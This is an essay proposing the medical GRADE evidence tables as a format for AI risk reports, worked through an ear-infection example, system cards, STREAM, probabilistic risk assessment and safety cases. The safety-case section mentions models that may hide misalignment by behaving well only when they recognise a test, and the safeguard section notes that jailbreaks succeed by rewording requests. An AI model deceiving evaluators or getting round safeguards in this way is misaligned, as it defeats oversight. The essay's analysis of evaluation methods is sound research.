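# GRADE summary-of-findings tables and evidence profiles as a format for AI risk reports

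## The two GRADE tables and how to read them

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system from medicine for rating how much trust a body of evidence deserves. Researchers use it after gathering the studies on a treatment, to tell doctors, patients or health officials what those studies show together. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). The text is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, which find and combine all the studies on a question.

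GRADE users present their results in two standard tables. The summary-of-findings table is the shorter one, for people making a decision. Each row covers one outcome, such as pain or death, and gives the size of the effect, the amount of evidence and a certainty rating. The evidence profile also records the judgment on each factor behind that rating.

Developers, government bodies and international panels write AI risk reports to assess the risks of AI systems for decision-makers. Like the medical tables, these reports have to present findings of very uneven strength to people who will not read the underlying studies. Whether the tables could help depends on how they work, and a published example about children's ear infections shows most of their features.

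### One rating for each outcome

GRADE users rate a body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on one outcome. They should rate it even when it consists of a single trial, according to Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a question-and-answer page for users of the system.

Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2011), in *GRADE guidelines*, explain why each outcome of a treatment needs its own grade. If everyone in a set of trials knows which patients are getting the drug, the trials give weaker evidence on strokes than on deaths, because wishful judgment can affect the diagnosis of a stroke but not the recording of a death. Researchers may also find out whether nearly every patient survived but lose touch with many of them before the quality-of-life questionnaire, which weakens the evidence on quality of life. Often the studies differ from row to row, with randomised trials supplying the evidence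 on benefits and observational studies the evidence on rare, serious harms. A single grade would not show readers that the evidence was firm on benefits and thin on harms.

A guideline panel sometimes needs an overall rating, and it usually takes the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*.

Each row must also compare results under two conditions. GRADE's developers designed the system for choosing between courses of action, not for questions about risk or prognosis.

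### The summary-of-findings table

The example asks what antibiotics do for acute otitis media, a painful infection of the middle ear. Four lines at the top fix the question. The patients are children with the infection, the setting is high- and middle-income countries, the intervention is antibiotics, and the comparison is placebo, a dummy treatment. Then come five rows, which Guyatt and colleagues fill in as follows (CI stands for confidence interval):

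| Outcome | Risk on placebo | Risk on antibiotics (95% CI) | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Children (trials) | Certainty | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain at 24 hours | 367 per 1,000 | 330 per 1,000 (286 to 382) | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) | 1,229 (5) | High | |
| Pain at 2 to 7 days | 257 per 1,000 | 185 per 1,000 (159 to 213) | 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) | 2,791 (10) | High | |
| Hearing at 1 month, inferred from abnormal tympanometry | 350 per 1,000 | 311 per 1,000 (262 to 375) | 0.89 (0.75 to 1.07) | 927 (4) | Moderate | |
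| Hearing at 3 months, inferred from abnormal tympanometry | 234 per 1,000 | 227 per 1,000 (178 to 290) | 0.97 (0.76 to 1.24) | 808 (3) | Moderate | |
| Vomiting, diarrhoea or rash | 113 per 1,000 | 156 per 1,000 (123 to 199) | 1.38 (1.09 to 1.76) | 1,401 (5) | Moderate | Trials in other illnesses might improve the evidence |

The row for pain at two to seven days is the easiest to read. The first number is the baseline risk, which is that 257 per 1,000 children still have pain at that point without antibiotics. This risk varied between trials, and the table uses the median of their placebo groups. The second number is the risk with antibiotics, 185 per 1,000. The risk ratio of 0.72 is the relative effect, the second risk divided by the first.

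The absolute effect is the difference between the two risks. Antibiotics spare 72 children in every 1,000 from pain at two to seven days. Of the other 928, about 185 have pain despite the drug and 743 would have been free of it anyway. A parent who hears only that antibiotics cut the risk of pain by 28% will probably imagine a larger benefit, which is a good reason to print both the relative and the absolute effect. Readers of the 2011 layout have to do the subtraction themselves, but in its handbook Cochrane now prefers a layout that prints the difference.

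The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. In this row the interval runs from 159 to 213 children per 1,000, so even its less favourable end is well below 257. The column after the risk ratio gives the amount of evidence, here ten trials with 2,791 children. The next column gives the certainty rating, which the published table also shows as four symbols, all filled in when the rating is high. An empty comments cell means only that there was nothing to add.

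### What the certainty rating means

A certainty rating expresses how confident the raters are that the true effect is close to the estimate. Older papers, the 2011 article among them, call it quality of evidence, and Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, treat the two terms as interchangeable. There are four levels, for which *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2*, a position paper of the Japanese Society for Dialysis Therapy, offers definitions along these lines:

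- High: the raters are very sure that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- Moderate: they have a fair degree of confidence in the estimate but cannot exclude a very different true effect.
- Low: their confidence is limited, and the true effect may well be very different.
- Very low: they have almost no confidence in the estimate and expect the true effect to be far from it.

GRADE's certainty rating is separate from the size of the effect. Reviewers can be highly certain that a treatment does almost nothing, or very uncertain about a benefit that appears enormous.

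The rating starts from the design of the studies, and *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the usual rule. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational and other non-randomised studies starts at low, because the people who get a treatment may differ from those who do not in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully remove. Raters who use ROBINS-I, a tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, may also start those studies at high, but they then generally take off two levels for the missing randomisation, which brings the rating down to low.

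The rule has an exception for harms that rarely occur without the intervention. Hardly anyone gets a perforated bowel in a given month without a medical procedure, so a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy could show without a control group that the examination causes about 0.85 perforations per 1,000. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues rate such evidence as high certainty.

From the starting level, raters can go down on five grounds:

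- Risk of bias: flaws in the design or conduct of the studies may have pushed their results systematically away from the truth.
- Inconsistency: the studies give widely differing results and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the people, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the studies do not match those in the question.
- Imprecision: the studies include so few people or events that the confidence interval takes in answers with different practical meanings.
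- Publication bias: researchers or sponsors have probably left studies unpublished because of their results.

A serious problem on one of these grounds lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two, with "very low" as the lowest rating. Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge because raters have to guess at studies they cannot see, but sometimes a regulator's files show its extent. Guyatt and colleagues cite a comparison of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive.

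Ratings can also go up, mainly for non-randomised studies. A risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 may raise the rating one level, and a ratio above 5 or below 0.2 may raise it two, because hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. A dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect, can also raise a rating, though it can mislead. Studies once found that pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption, but the cause turned out to be smoking, since heavier smokers drank more coffee. Cochrane's handbook also allows a higher rating when every plausible bias would have worked against the effect the studies found, but *Core GRADE 4* keeps only the first two reasons.

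Under these rules, the high rating in the first row of the ear-infection table looks less secure. The risk ratio for pain at 24 hours is 0.90, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.04, so the data fit both a modest benefit and a very slight harm. The 2011 paper found no serious imprecision and rated the row high. Under current advice, the rating depends on what the raters want to be certain of. If they are asking whether antibiotics have any effect on pain at 24 hours, an interval that includes a ratio of 1 always lowers the rating by at least one level, according to Clarity Research, and the row could be moderate at best. If they are asking whether the benefit is large enough to matter, they must first specify how many fewer children in pain would matter.

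### What the evidence profile adds

The evidence profile has the same five rows as the short table but also shows the reasoning behind the ratings. For pain at two to seven days, it records ten randomised trials and has a separate cell for each ground for downgrading. Four of the cells report no serious problem, and the fifth describes publication bias as "undetected", because nobody can rule it out. The profile therefore shows that the raters considered publication bias and what they concluded, which a reader couldn't tell from a high rating in the short table.

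It also gives the raw counts. At two to seven days, 303 of 1,366 children on placebo had pain, compared with 228 of 1,425 on antibiotics. The placebo count works out to 222 per 1,000, not 257, because it pools all the children, while the table's baseline is the median across trials. The profile also lists the absolute difference, which is 72 fewer children per 1,000, with an interval from 44 to 98. It is less informative than the short table when the interval for an effect includes the possibility of no difference. In that case the 2011 profile has only "Not Significant" under the absolute effect, while the short table gives a range. In its handbook, Cochrane now tells authors to avoid that phrase when they explain a rating.

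Guyatt and colleagues intend the evidence profile for review authors, for whoever prepares the summary-of-findings table, and for anyone who wants to question a rating. They also want guideline panels to use it to make sure their members agree on the judgments. The summary-of-findings table is for a wider audience, including the people who will act on the review. Its columns are ordered roughly from most to least important, and the detailed judgments are condensed into footnotes.

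In practice, authors fill in the evidence profile first, and GRADEpro software can then convert it into the shorter summary-of-findings table. Schünemann and colleagues report that Cochrane reviews rarely publish their profiles, so a reader who doubts a rating may have only the footnotes to consult. Cochrane requires authors to justify every rating, and its handbook suggests explaining even a decision not to downgrade if others are likely to dispute it.

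### Two downgrades, one of them contested

The hearing rows are based on trials that used tympanometry rather than hearing tests. Tympanometry measures how the eardrum moves as air pressure changes, and an abnormal result suggests fluid in the middle ear. This result is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters. The 350 per 1,000 in the placebo column are children with an abnormal reading, and some of them may hear perfectly well. The row's title gives both the outcome parents care about and the measure used to infer it.

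In the profile, the only serious problem with the hearing rows is indirectness, which lowers their rating from high to moderate. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, vary the reduction for a surrogate according to how likely it is that a change in the surrogate will bring a change in the outcome itself. For broken bones in patients with kidney failure, they would take off two levels if the studies measured only calcium and phosphate metabolism, and perhaps one if they measured bone density, which probably predicts fractures better. Surrogates worry them more than any other form of indirectness, because treatments that improved a surrogate have often disappointed when trials later measured what patients care about.

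Guyatt and colleagues call the rating for vomiting, diarrhoea and rash the most difficult judgment in the table. In relative terms, the trials agreed reasonably well that antibiotics increase side effects, but the share of children who had side effects ranged from 1% in some trials to 56% in others. Some of that spread is probably due to differences between the drugs, since amoxicillin causes more side effects than penicillin. Most of the events behind the increase came from a single trial, which had the highest risk of bias of any included.

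The raters lowered the rating by one level for inconsistency. They acknowledge in a footnote to the table that this departs from GRADE's usual rule, under which raters look for inconsistency in relative effects, because the relative effects here were consistent. Leaving the row at high could be defended on that ground, and so could lowering it to low, with one level off for inconsistency and another for the biased trial. The raters would have preferred evidence on side effects from trials of the same antibiotics in children with other illnesses, but they had not gathered it.

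The defence of the "moderate" rating is that certainty is a continuum, so several small concerns can together justify lowering the rating by one level, even if none would be enough alone. Under GRADE, raters should then name the concern that weighed most and record the others. Reasonable people will still disagree over close calls, but they can see exactly where they disagree.

Clarity Research goes further and holds that a rating should match the raters' considered overall impression. If the rules seem to yield a higher certainty than an informed rater feels, the rater should recheck how they applied the rules. This makes GRADE much less mechanical than its tables look. Two competent teams can give the same evidence different labels, so a reader needs their written reasons to decide whether to agree with either.

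### What the 2025 guidance asks for

The most recent advice on the short table comes from Core GRADE, a pared-down version of GRADE for comparing one treatment with one alternative. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) is the first of seven papers in the medical journal *BMJ*. A group of GRADE methodologists wrote the series without formal endorsement from the GRADE Working Group, which maintains the system.

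Guyatt, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 6*, cover the summary-of-findings table. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a post in which the health network Healthcare Information For All passed on the paper's summary points, fills in some details. Together they ask for:

- the outcomes that matter to patients, harms as well as benefits
- the relative and the absolute effect on each outcome
- a certainty rating for each outcome
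- the reasons for rating up or down
- a plain-language summary, which in practice is a short sentence for each row
- separate rows for groups with very different baseline risks, and, where the evidence for a difference is credible, for groups in which the treatment works differently
- for outcomes measured on a scale, the units and the smallest difference that patients would consider important; where studies used different scales, authors can convert the results to a single one.

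The ear-infection table already meets most of this. It gives its reasons for downgrading in footnotes, but it has no plain-language summary.

Cochrane's handbook prints a newer table that does, on whether probiotics prevent diarrhoea in children taking antibiotics, with separate rows for younger and older children. Among those under five, diarrhoea affected 22.3% without probiotics and 8.9% with them, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. The certainty cell lists the evidence as moderate because of risk of bias, and the last cell reads that probiotics probably decrease the incidence of diarrhoea. For children over five, the estimated reduction is only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes a small increase. The certainty is low because of risk of bias and imprecision, so the last cell uses "may" instead of "probably". In the same format, the disputed row of the 2011 table would read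 that antibiotics probably increase vomiting, diarrhoea or rash.

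## How AI risk reports present their evidence now

For each outcome, a GRADE table for an AI risk report would need a comparison, the size of the effect, the amount of evidence, a certainty rating and the reasons for that rating. The obvious places to look for this information are the international review of research on AI risks and the system cards that developers publish with new models, which describe each model's tests and safeguards.

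The review is the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It covers evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. World leaders asked for the series at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released system cards in September and November 2026, and another developer, OpenAI, released one in November.

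### Four findings from current reports

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-written messages can shift people's beliefs as effectively as human-written ones, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic tested whether a version with no safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive.

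The biological risk tests in the November card, for Mythos 5.2, include an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in a newsletter post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

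| Finding | Comparison | Size of effect | Amount of evidence | Certainty | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (Bengio and colleagues) | Human-written content | "As effective", no figure | Not given | Only the word "can" | Experimental settings |
| Software vulnerabilities (Bengio and colleagues) | None | 77% found | One competition | No rating | None for the figure itself |
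| Influence campaign (Anthropic, September) | Anthropic's own threshold | Within the threshold range | One evaluation | "Inconclusive" | Saturated test, simulated targets |
| Biology exercise (Anthropic's November card, quoted by Mowshowitz) | Graders' estimate of the work without the model | 15 working days | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | No rating | Low feasibility scores, trouble with tools, poor judgment by the model |

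The first three findings come from the executive summaries of reports that also have longer chapters. It is still fair to judge the summaries alone, because GRADE's short table is also meant for people who read no further.

The persuasion finding has the clearest comparison, but readers can't tell from it how much harm to expect. AI and human-written messages could be equally effective even if both changed hardly anyone's mind. To report an absolute effect in a table, researchers would need a third group of people who read no persuasive message.

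The software finding has a percentage but no comparison. Policymakers would want to know what human experts or older scanning tools found in the same software, and how many vulnerabilities there were. Ten out of 13 and 770 out of 1,000 are both 77%, but the first would be much weaker evidence. Finding vulnerabilities is also not a harm in itself, because defenders do it too. Bengio and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

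No team in the biology exercise worked without the model, so the comparison relies on guesses. Graders guessed how long the work would have taken without it. Among participants, 13 of 16 in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and 14 of 16 in one about rare earths said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Even if these opinions are accurate, 16 people is a small sample. Treated as a random sample, 13 out of 16 has a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 93%. A stronger design would have randomly assigned some teams to work without the model.

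Anthropic is more open about its reasons for doubt. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says that no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. It also says that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

The influence-campaign result comes closest to a GRADE footnote, because Anthropic names the two weaknesses that led it to call the result "inconclusive". One is that the targets were simulated people, which GRADE raters would treat as indirectness. The other is that the test appears saturated, meaning that scores are so near the top of the scale that it can no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. Saturation is not among GRADE's five grounds for downgrading, though a rater could extend indirectness to cover it by arguing that a saturated test no longer measures the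 ability in question. The label "inconclusive" also differs from a low GRADE rating, because GRADE raters still report an estimate when they have little confidence in it.

### Words in place of a confidence scale

In the executive summary and introduction of the International Report, Bengio and colleagues use words such as "likely", "plausible" and "early evidence". They don't define these words or give a fixed scale of confidence, so two readers can take the same word to mean quite different odds.

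The sentence on jobs shows why this matters. It reports that early evidence "shows no effect on overall employment", although there are some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. "No effect" could mean that large studies have put the effect very close to zero, or that the studies are too small or too recent to detect a change already under way. A policymaker might do nothing in the first case and pay for better data in the second. An interval and a certainty rating beside the finding would let the reader tell which meaning applies.

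The introduction has a rough substitute for ratings. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base uneven. They describe robust empirical evidence on some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but only modelling, laboratory studies and theory on others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities. This is useful, but it applies to whole topics. The evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks is much firmer than the evidence on whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, and GRADE users would rate the two separately.

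### Verdicts against thresholds

Developers organise much of their evidence around thresholds, which are capability levels they have decided in advance to treat as more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of tests for "High" biological capabilities, another for "Critical" ones, and a third headed "Additional informational assessments". Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 threshold because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make a new weapon.

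A threshold verdict helps in deciding which safeguards to apply, but is a poor substitute for an effect estimate, partly because the threshold can change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a news article on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company changed its trigger for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In that report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant threat actors significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. A reader who compared only the verdicts from before and after the change could miss that the threshold was different.

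Readers also can't always tell what result would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed the decision.

Threshold verdicts and risk levels can also merge the estimate of a risk with the certainty of that estimate, which GRADE reports separately. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In a GRADE table, such incidents could lower the certainty rating without changing the estimate.

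Anthropic's approach has a reasonable basis, because becoming less sure that a risk is tiny raises the expected harm. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall chance is about 2 in 10,000. If the assessor's confidence drops to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 11 in 10,000, even though neither scenario has become worse. But a reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell whether the rating reflects more evidence of danger or less evidence of safety.

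Many of the tests behind these verdicts use surrogate tasks, and developers sometimes acknowledge this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and is tested on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model devises new methods in computational biology, which OpenAI calls a "useful proxy" for the kind of scientific creativity that could lead to threats. An outside group, Sequitur Research, had the model modify the DNA of harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. How far a GRADE rater would mark down this evidence for indirectness depends on how well success at such tasks predicts the ability to cause harm.

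Outsiders would also have trouble rating evidence they cannot see. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had access to an internal review, some results of internal monitoring, details of a staff survey and five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. Anyone filling in an evidence profile from the public version would lack this material. Cochrane reviewers face the same difficulty with unpublished drug trials, but they can at least hope to find several independent groups studying the same drug, whereas the developer controls nearly all access to an unreleased model.

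### STREAM

The most detailed remedy for gaps like these is a reporting standard, set out by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, for chemical and biological capabilities. Developers can fill in a three-page template, and outsiders can use the same criteria to score a published report. The checklist has six parts:

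1. Threat relevance: the danger that the test bears on, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and a sample question with the model's response.
2. Test construction: the number and type of questions, the scoring method and the quality checks. If people graded the answers, the report describes them and how far they agreed. If another model did, the report identifies it and states whether anyone checked its grades.
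3. Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the methods the testers used to draw out the model's best performance.
4. Model performance: typical or maximum scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions.
5. Baseline: how people did on the same test, who they were and how the testers recruited them. Where there is no human baseline, the report explains why and gives another point of comparison.
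6. Interpretation: what the developer concludes about the risk and what would prove that conclusion wrong. The report also includes predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Most of these items address problems that other researchers had already found in developers' reports. Some developers have claimed that a model scored above the human average without saying which humans they meant. Low scores can be just as hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it badly, or its safeguards may have blocked the answers. OpenAI once changed a published benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can understand what changed only if the developer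 documents it.

Publishing everything could help someone build a weapon, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the underlying tests. A badly designed benchmark could therefore earn full marks if its developer described it completely. STREAM also deals with one test at a time, whereas a GRADE rating covers every study of an outcome. One of its models is CONSORT, the checklist for reporting clinical trials, and STREAM relates to GRADE much as CONSORT does in medicine, by asking for the complete reports that raters need. Raters need the baseline to make a comparison, the number of runs to judge imprecision, and the elicitation details to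 judge bias.

STREAM covers some items that have no column in a GRADE table, such as which results would have changed the developer's mind and how long staff had to consider the results before release. Both matter more when a company reviews its own product than when an academic team reviews other people's trials.

Outsiders have begun to assess system cards as documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It aims to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards are, not to evaluate the models.

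### The probabilistic report card

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers have to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems. Assessors first go through a list of a system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use, and look for hazards in each. They then trace how those aspects could lead to harm in society. For each risk, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. Software combines the results into a report card with aggregated risk estimates.

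This example uses invented numbers to show how the probabilities in a pathway combine. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that a group tries to use a model for an attack, a 20% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it, and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack per year. If the safeguards actually fail 60% of the time, the chance is 3 in 1,000. Multiplying is valid only if each percentage is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened, since a group determined enough to try may also be unusually good at getting past safeguards.

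The report card can include disasters that have never occurred and give their likelihood and severity. A GRADE table can't do this without a body of evidence on the outcome. The card is also better suited to showing how a harm would come about, which helps people decide where to intervene.

A likelihood band does not show how strong the evidence behind it is. Analysts might place a risk in the "1 in 1,000" band after counting hundreds of incidents, or because three people in a meeting judged it plausible. The assessors' notes should record which, but someone who reads only the card would see the same band in both cases. GRADE tables include a certainty column to show this difference. They also compare two courses of action, whereas a total risk score for an AI system does not show how much of that risk would exist without the system.

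### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil write them to persuade a regulator. The author states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and supports each with evidence. A critic can then dispute the evidence, or accept it and deny that the conclusion follows.

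Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. Its chapter on misalignment bases an overall risk assessment on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Claims 5 and 6 concern mitigation, so the argument does not depend entirely on the models being well behaved. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and a weakness in the threat modelling could undermine all the other claims.

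Claim 3 rests on four smaller claims. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current models each suggest that hidden misalignment of this kind is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of the training that the models actually received each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from these that it is "very unlikely", which is a stronger conclusion than any of the four supports alone.

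That reasoning can be sound, provided the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and each line of evidence halves them. Four independent lines bring the odds to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If all four share the same flaw, together they may be little stronger than one, which would leave the odds at about 1 to 8, or 11%. One plausible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could make several kinds of assessment misleading at once.

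GRADE tables rate the certainty of each finding but don't show how the findings combine to support a conclusion about the whole system. Safety cases show this, so they are the better format for deciding whether a company should release a model.

The weakness of a safety case is that the developer starts from the conclusion, looks for evidence that supports each claim, and may search less hard for evidence against it. GRADE users are supposed to gather every relevant study before reaching a conclusion, whatever the results, and to include harms as well as benefits. The verbal likelihoods are also harder to check than a GRADE rating, because there is no standard list of reasons for moving from "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely". The two formats can be combined by using a GRADE table as the evidence for a safety case claim that rests on several comparable studies.

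### What the law requires

In its September card, Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They may put all of this in a system card. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

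The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. In it they must justify accepting the model's systemic risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. None of the three sets of rules prescribes a table, a certainty scale or any other fixed format for the evidence, so a developer could already submit GRADE tables.

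## Which claims about AI risk fit the table

Anyone putting an AI risk report into GRADE tables would first have to sort its findings. A standard row, like those in the ear-infection table, shows a difference between two conditions. Many findings about AI are instead that a model can do something, that a harm has occurred, or that a harm is likely in future. GRADE methodologists have designed other formats that suit some of these, and the rest belong in a list or ordinary text.

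### A test for a standard row

Four questions decide whether a claim can fill a standard row:

1. Comparison: which two conditions does the claim set against each other?
2. Outcome: what happens, and to whom, defined closely enough that two people would count the same cases?
3. Measured effect: has anyone observed the outcome under both conditions, so that there is a difference to report?
4. Body of evidence: which studies bear on that outcome, and has anyone searched for all of them?

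The first two come directly from GRADE practice. In the *GRADE Handbook*, Schünemann and colleagues tell users to define the population, the alternative courses of action and the outcomes before they look for studies.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. The claim compares people who rely on the tools with people who don't. It needs two rows because it has two outcomes, and both need a sharper definition. For automation bias, researchers could give everyone the same problems, show half the people a wrong answer from an AI system, and count how many in each half get the problems wrong. The difference between the halves would be the effect. With a few experiments like that, a rater could fill in the row in much the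 same way as the one for ear pain.

The finding on jobs is harder to fit into the table because economists have no country without AI to use as a control. They can, however, compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. A row based on that comparison would pass the test, although it would start at low certainty because the evidence is observational. The finding would need two rows, one for overall employment and one for demand for early-career workers.

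The agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a software competition fails on the first question.

### The effect of a safeguard

Claims about safeguards should suit the table best, because safeguards are the closest thing in AI safety to a medical treatment. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks designed to draw harmful outputs from AI systems have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes obtain such outputs by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A row could compare a model with and without a particular safeguard, and its outcome would be an attacker obtaining a harmful answer.

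That outcome is incomplete without the number of attempts each attacker gets. Suppose each attempt on an unprotected model has a 2% chance of success, a safeguard cuts this to 1%, and the attempts are independent. If attackers try once, the risk ratio is 0.5 and the safeguard stops 10 of every 1,000 attackers from succeeding. If they try 100 times, about 87% succeed at least once without the safeguard and 63% with it, so the risk ratio is 0.73 and the safeguard stops about 233 of every 1,000. A row that left out the number of attempts could therefore make the same safeguard look either trivial or impressive.

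*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, recorded attack results together with the target model, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the judge (the person or model that decided whether an answer was harmful). Where a paper left these details out, the survey kept only a narrower claim in words. It also recorded how much each defence reduced the model's usefulness. In a GRADE table, this would be a separate row for legitimate requests that the protected model refuses.

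Ulurmak and Kurban did not calculate an average effect, because the studies used such different benchmarks, attackers and judges that an average would have meant little. A row in the table does not need an average. *Rating the certainty in evidence in the absence of a single estimate* (Siedler, 2020) summarises a method that Murad and colleagues published in 2017 for evidence that is too sparse or too varied to pool. Raters apply the usual grounds for downgrading by looking across the studies. They consider whether the effects are similar in direction and size, how many people or events the studies include in total, and whether the confidence intervals of the largest studies include both no effect and an important effect.

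In Cochrane's handbook, Schünemann and colleagues tell authors to enter such results as text in the results columns. A row on a safeguard might then read "attack success fell in nine of ten studies, by 5 to 60 percentage points". The range matters as much as the count, because the count alone doesn't distinguish a fall of one point from a fall of sixty.

### GRADE's own limits

Guyatt and colleagues list five limitations of GRADE. The first is a serious one for AI risk reports: they did not develop GRADE for questions about risk or prognosis, though they add that evidence on risk can help estimate how much a treatment achieves. They also say that nearly all experience with GRADE comes from clinical questions, and they expect special challenges in applying it to public health and health systems, which are closer to clinical practice than technology regulation is.

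Guyatt and colleagues also advise against modified versions of GRADE because the parts of the process depend on one another, altered versions may confuse readers, and the aim is a single system that doctors, policymakers and patients can get used to. Changing the layout is acceptable, and they expect different audiences to need different columns.

If a team assessing AI risk added "saturated test" as a sixth ground for downgrading, or decided that laboratory demonstrations start at moderate certainty, its ratings would look like medical ones but mean something else. It would be safer to use the several extensions that GRADE methodologists have published and to give anything else a different name. *Developing WHO guidelines*, a paper on the World Health Organization's use of mathematical models, lists prognosis and diagnostic accuracy among the questions that GRADE addresses.

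### How often incidents occur

Bengio and colleagues report that people misuse AI systems to produce material for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. A claim about how common something is involves only one condition. Doctors face the same kind of question when a patient asks how likely a disease is to return.

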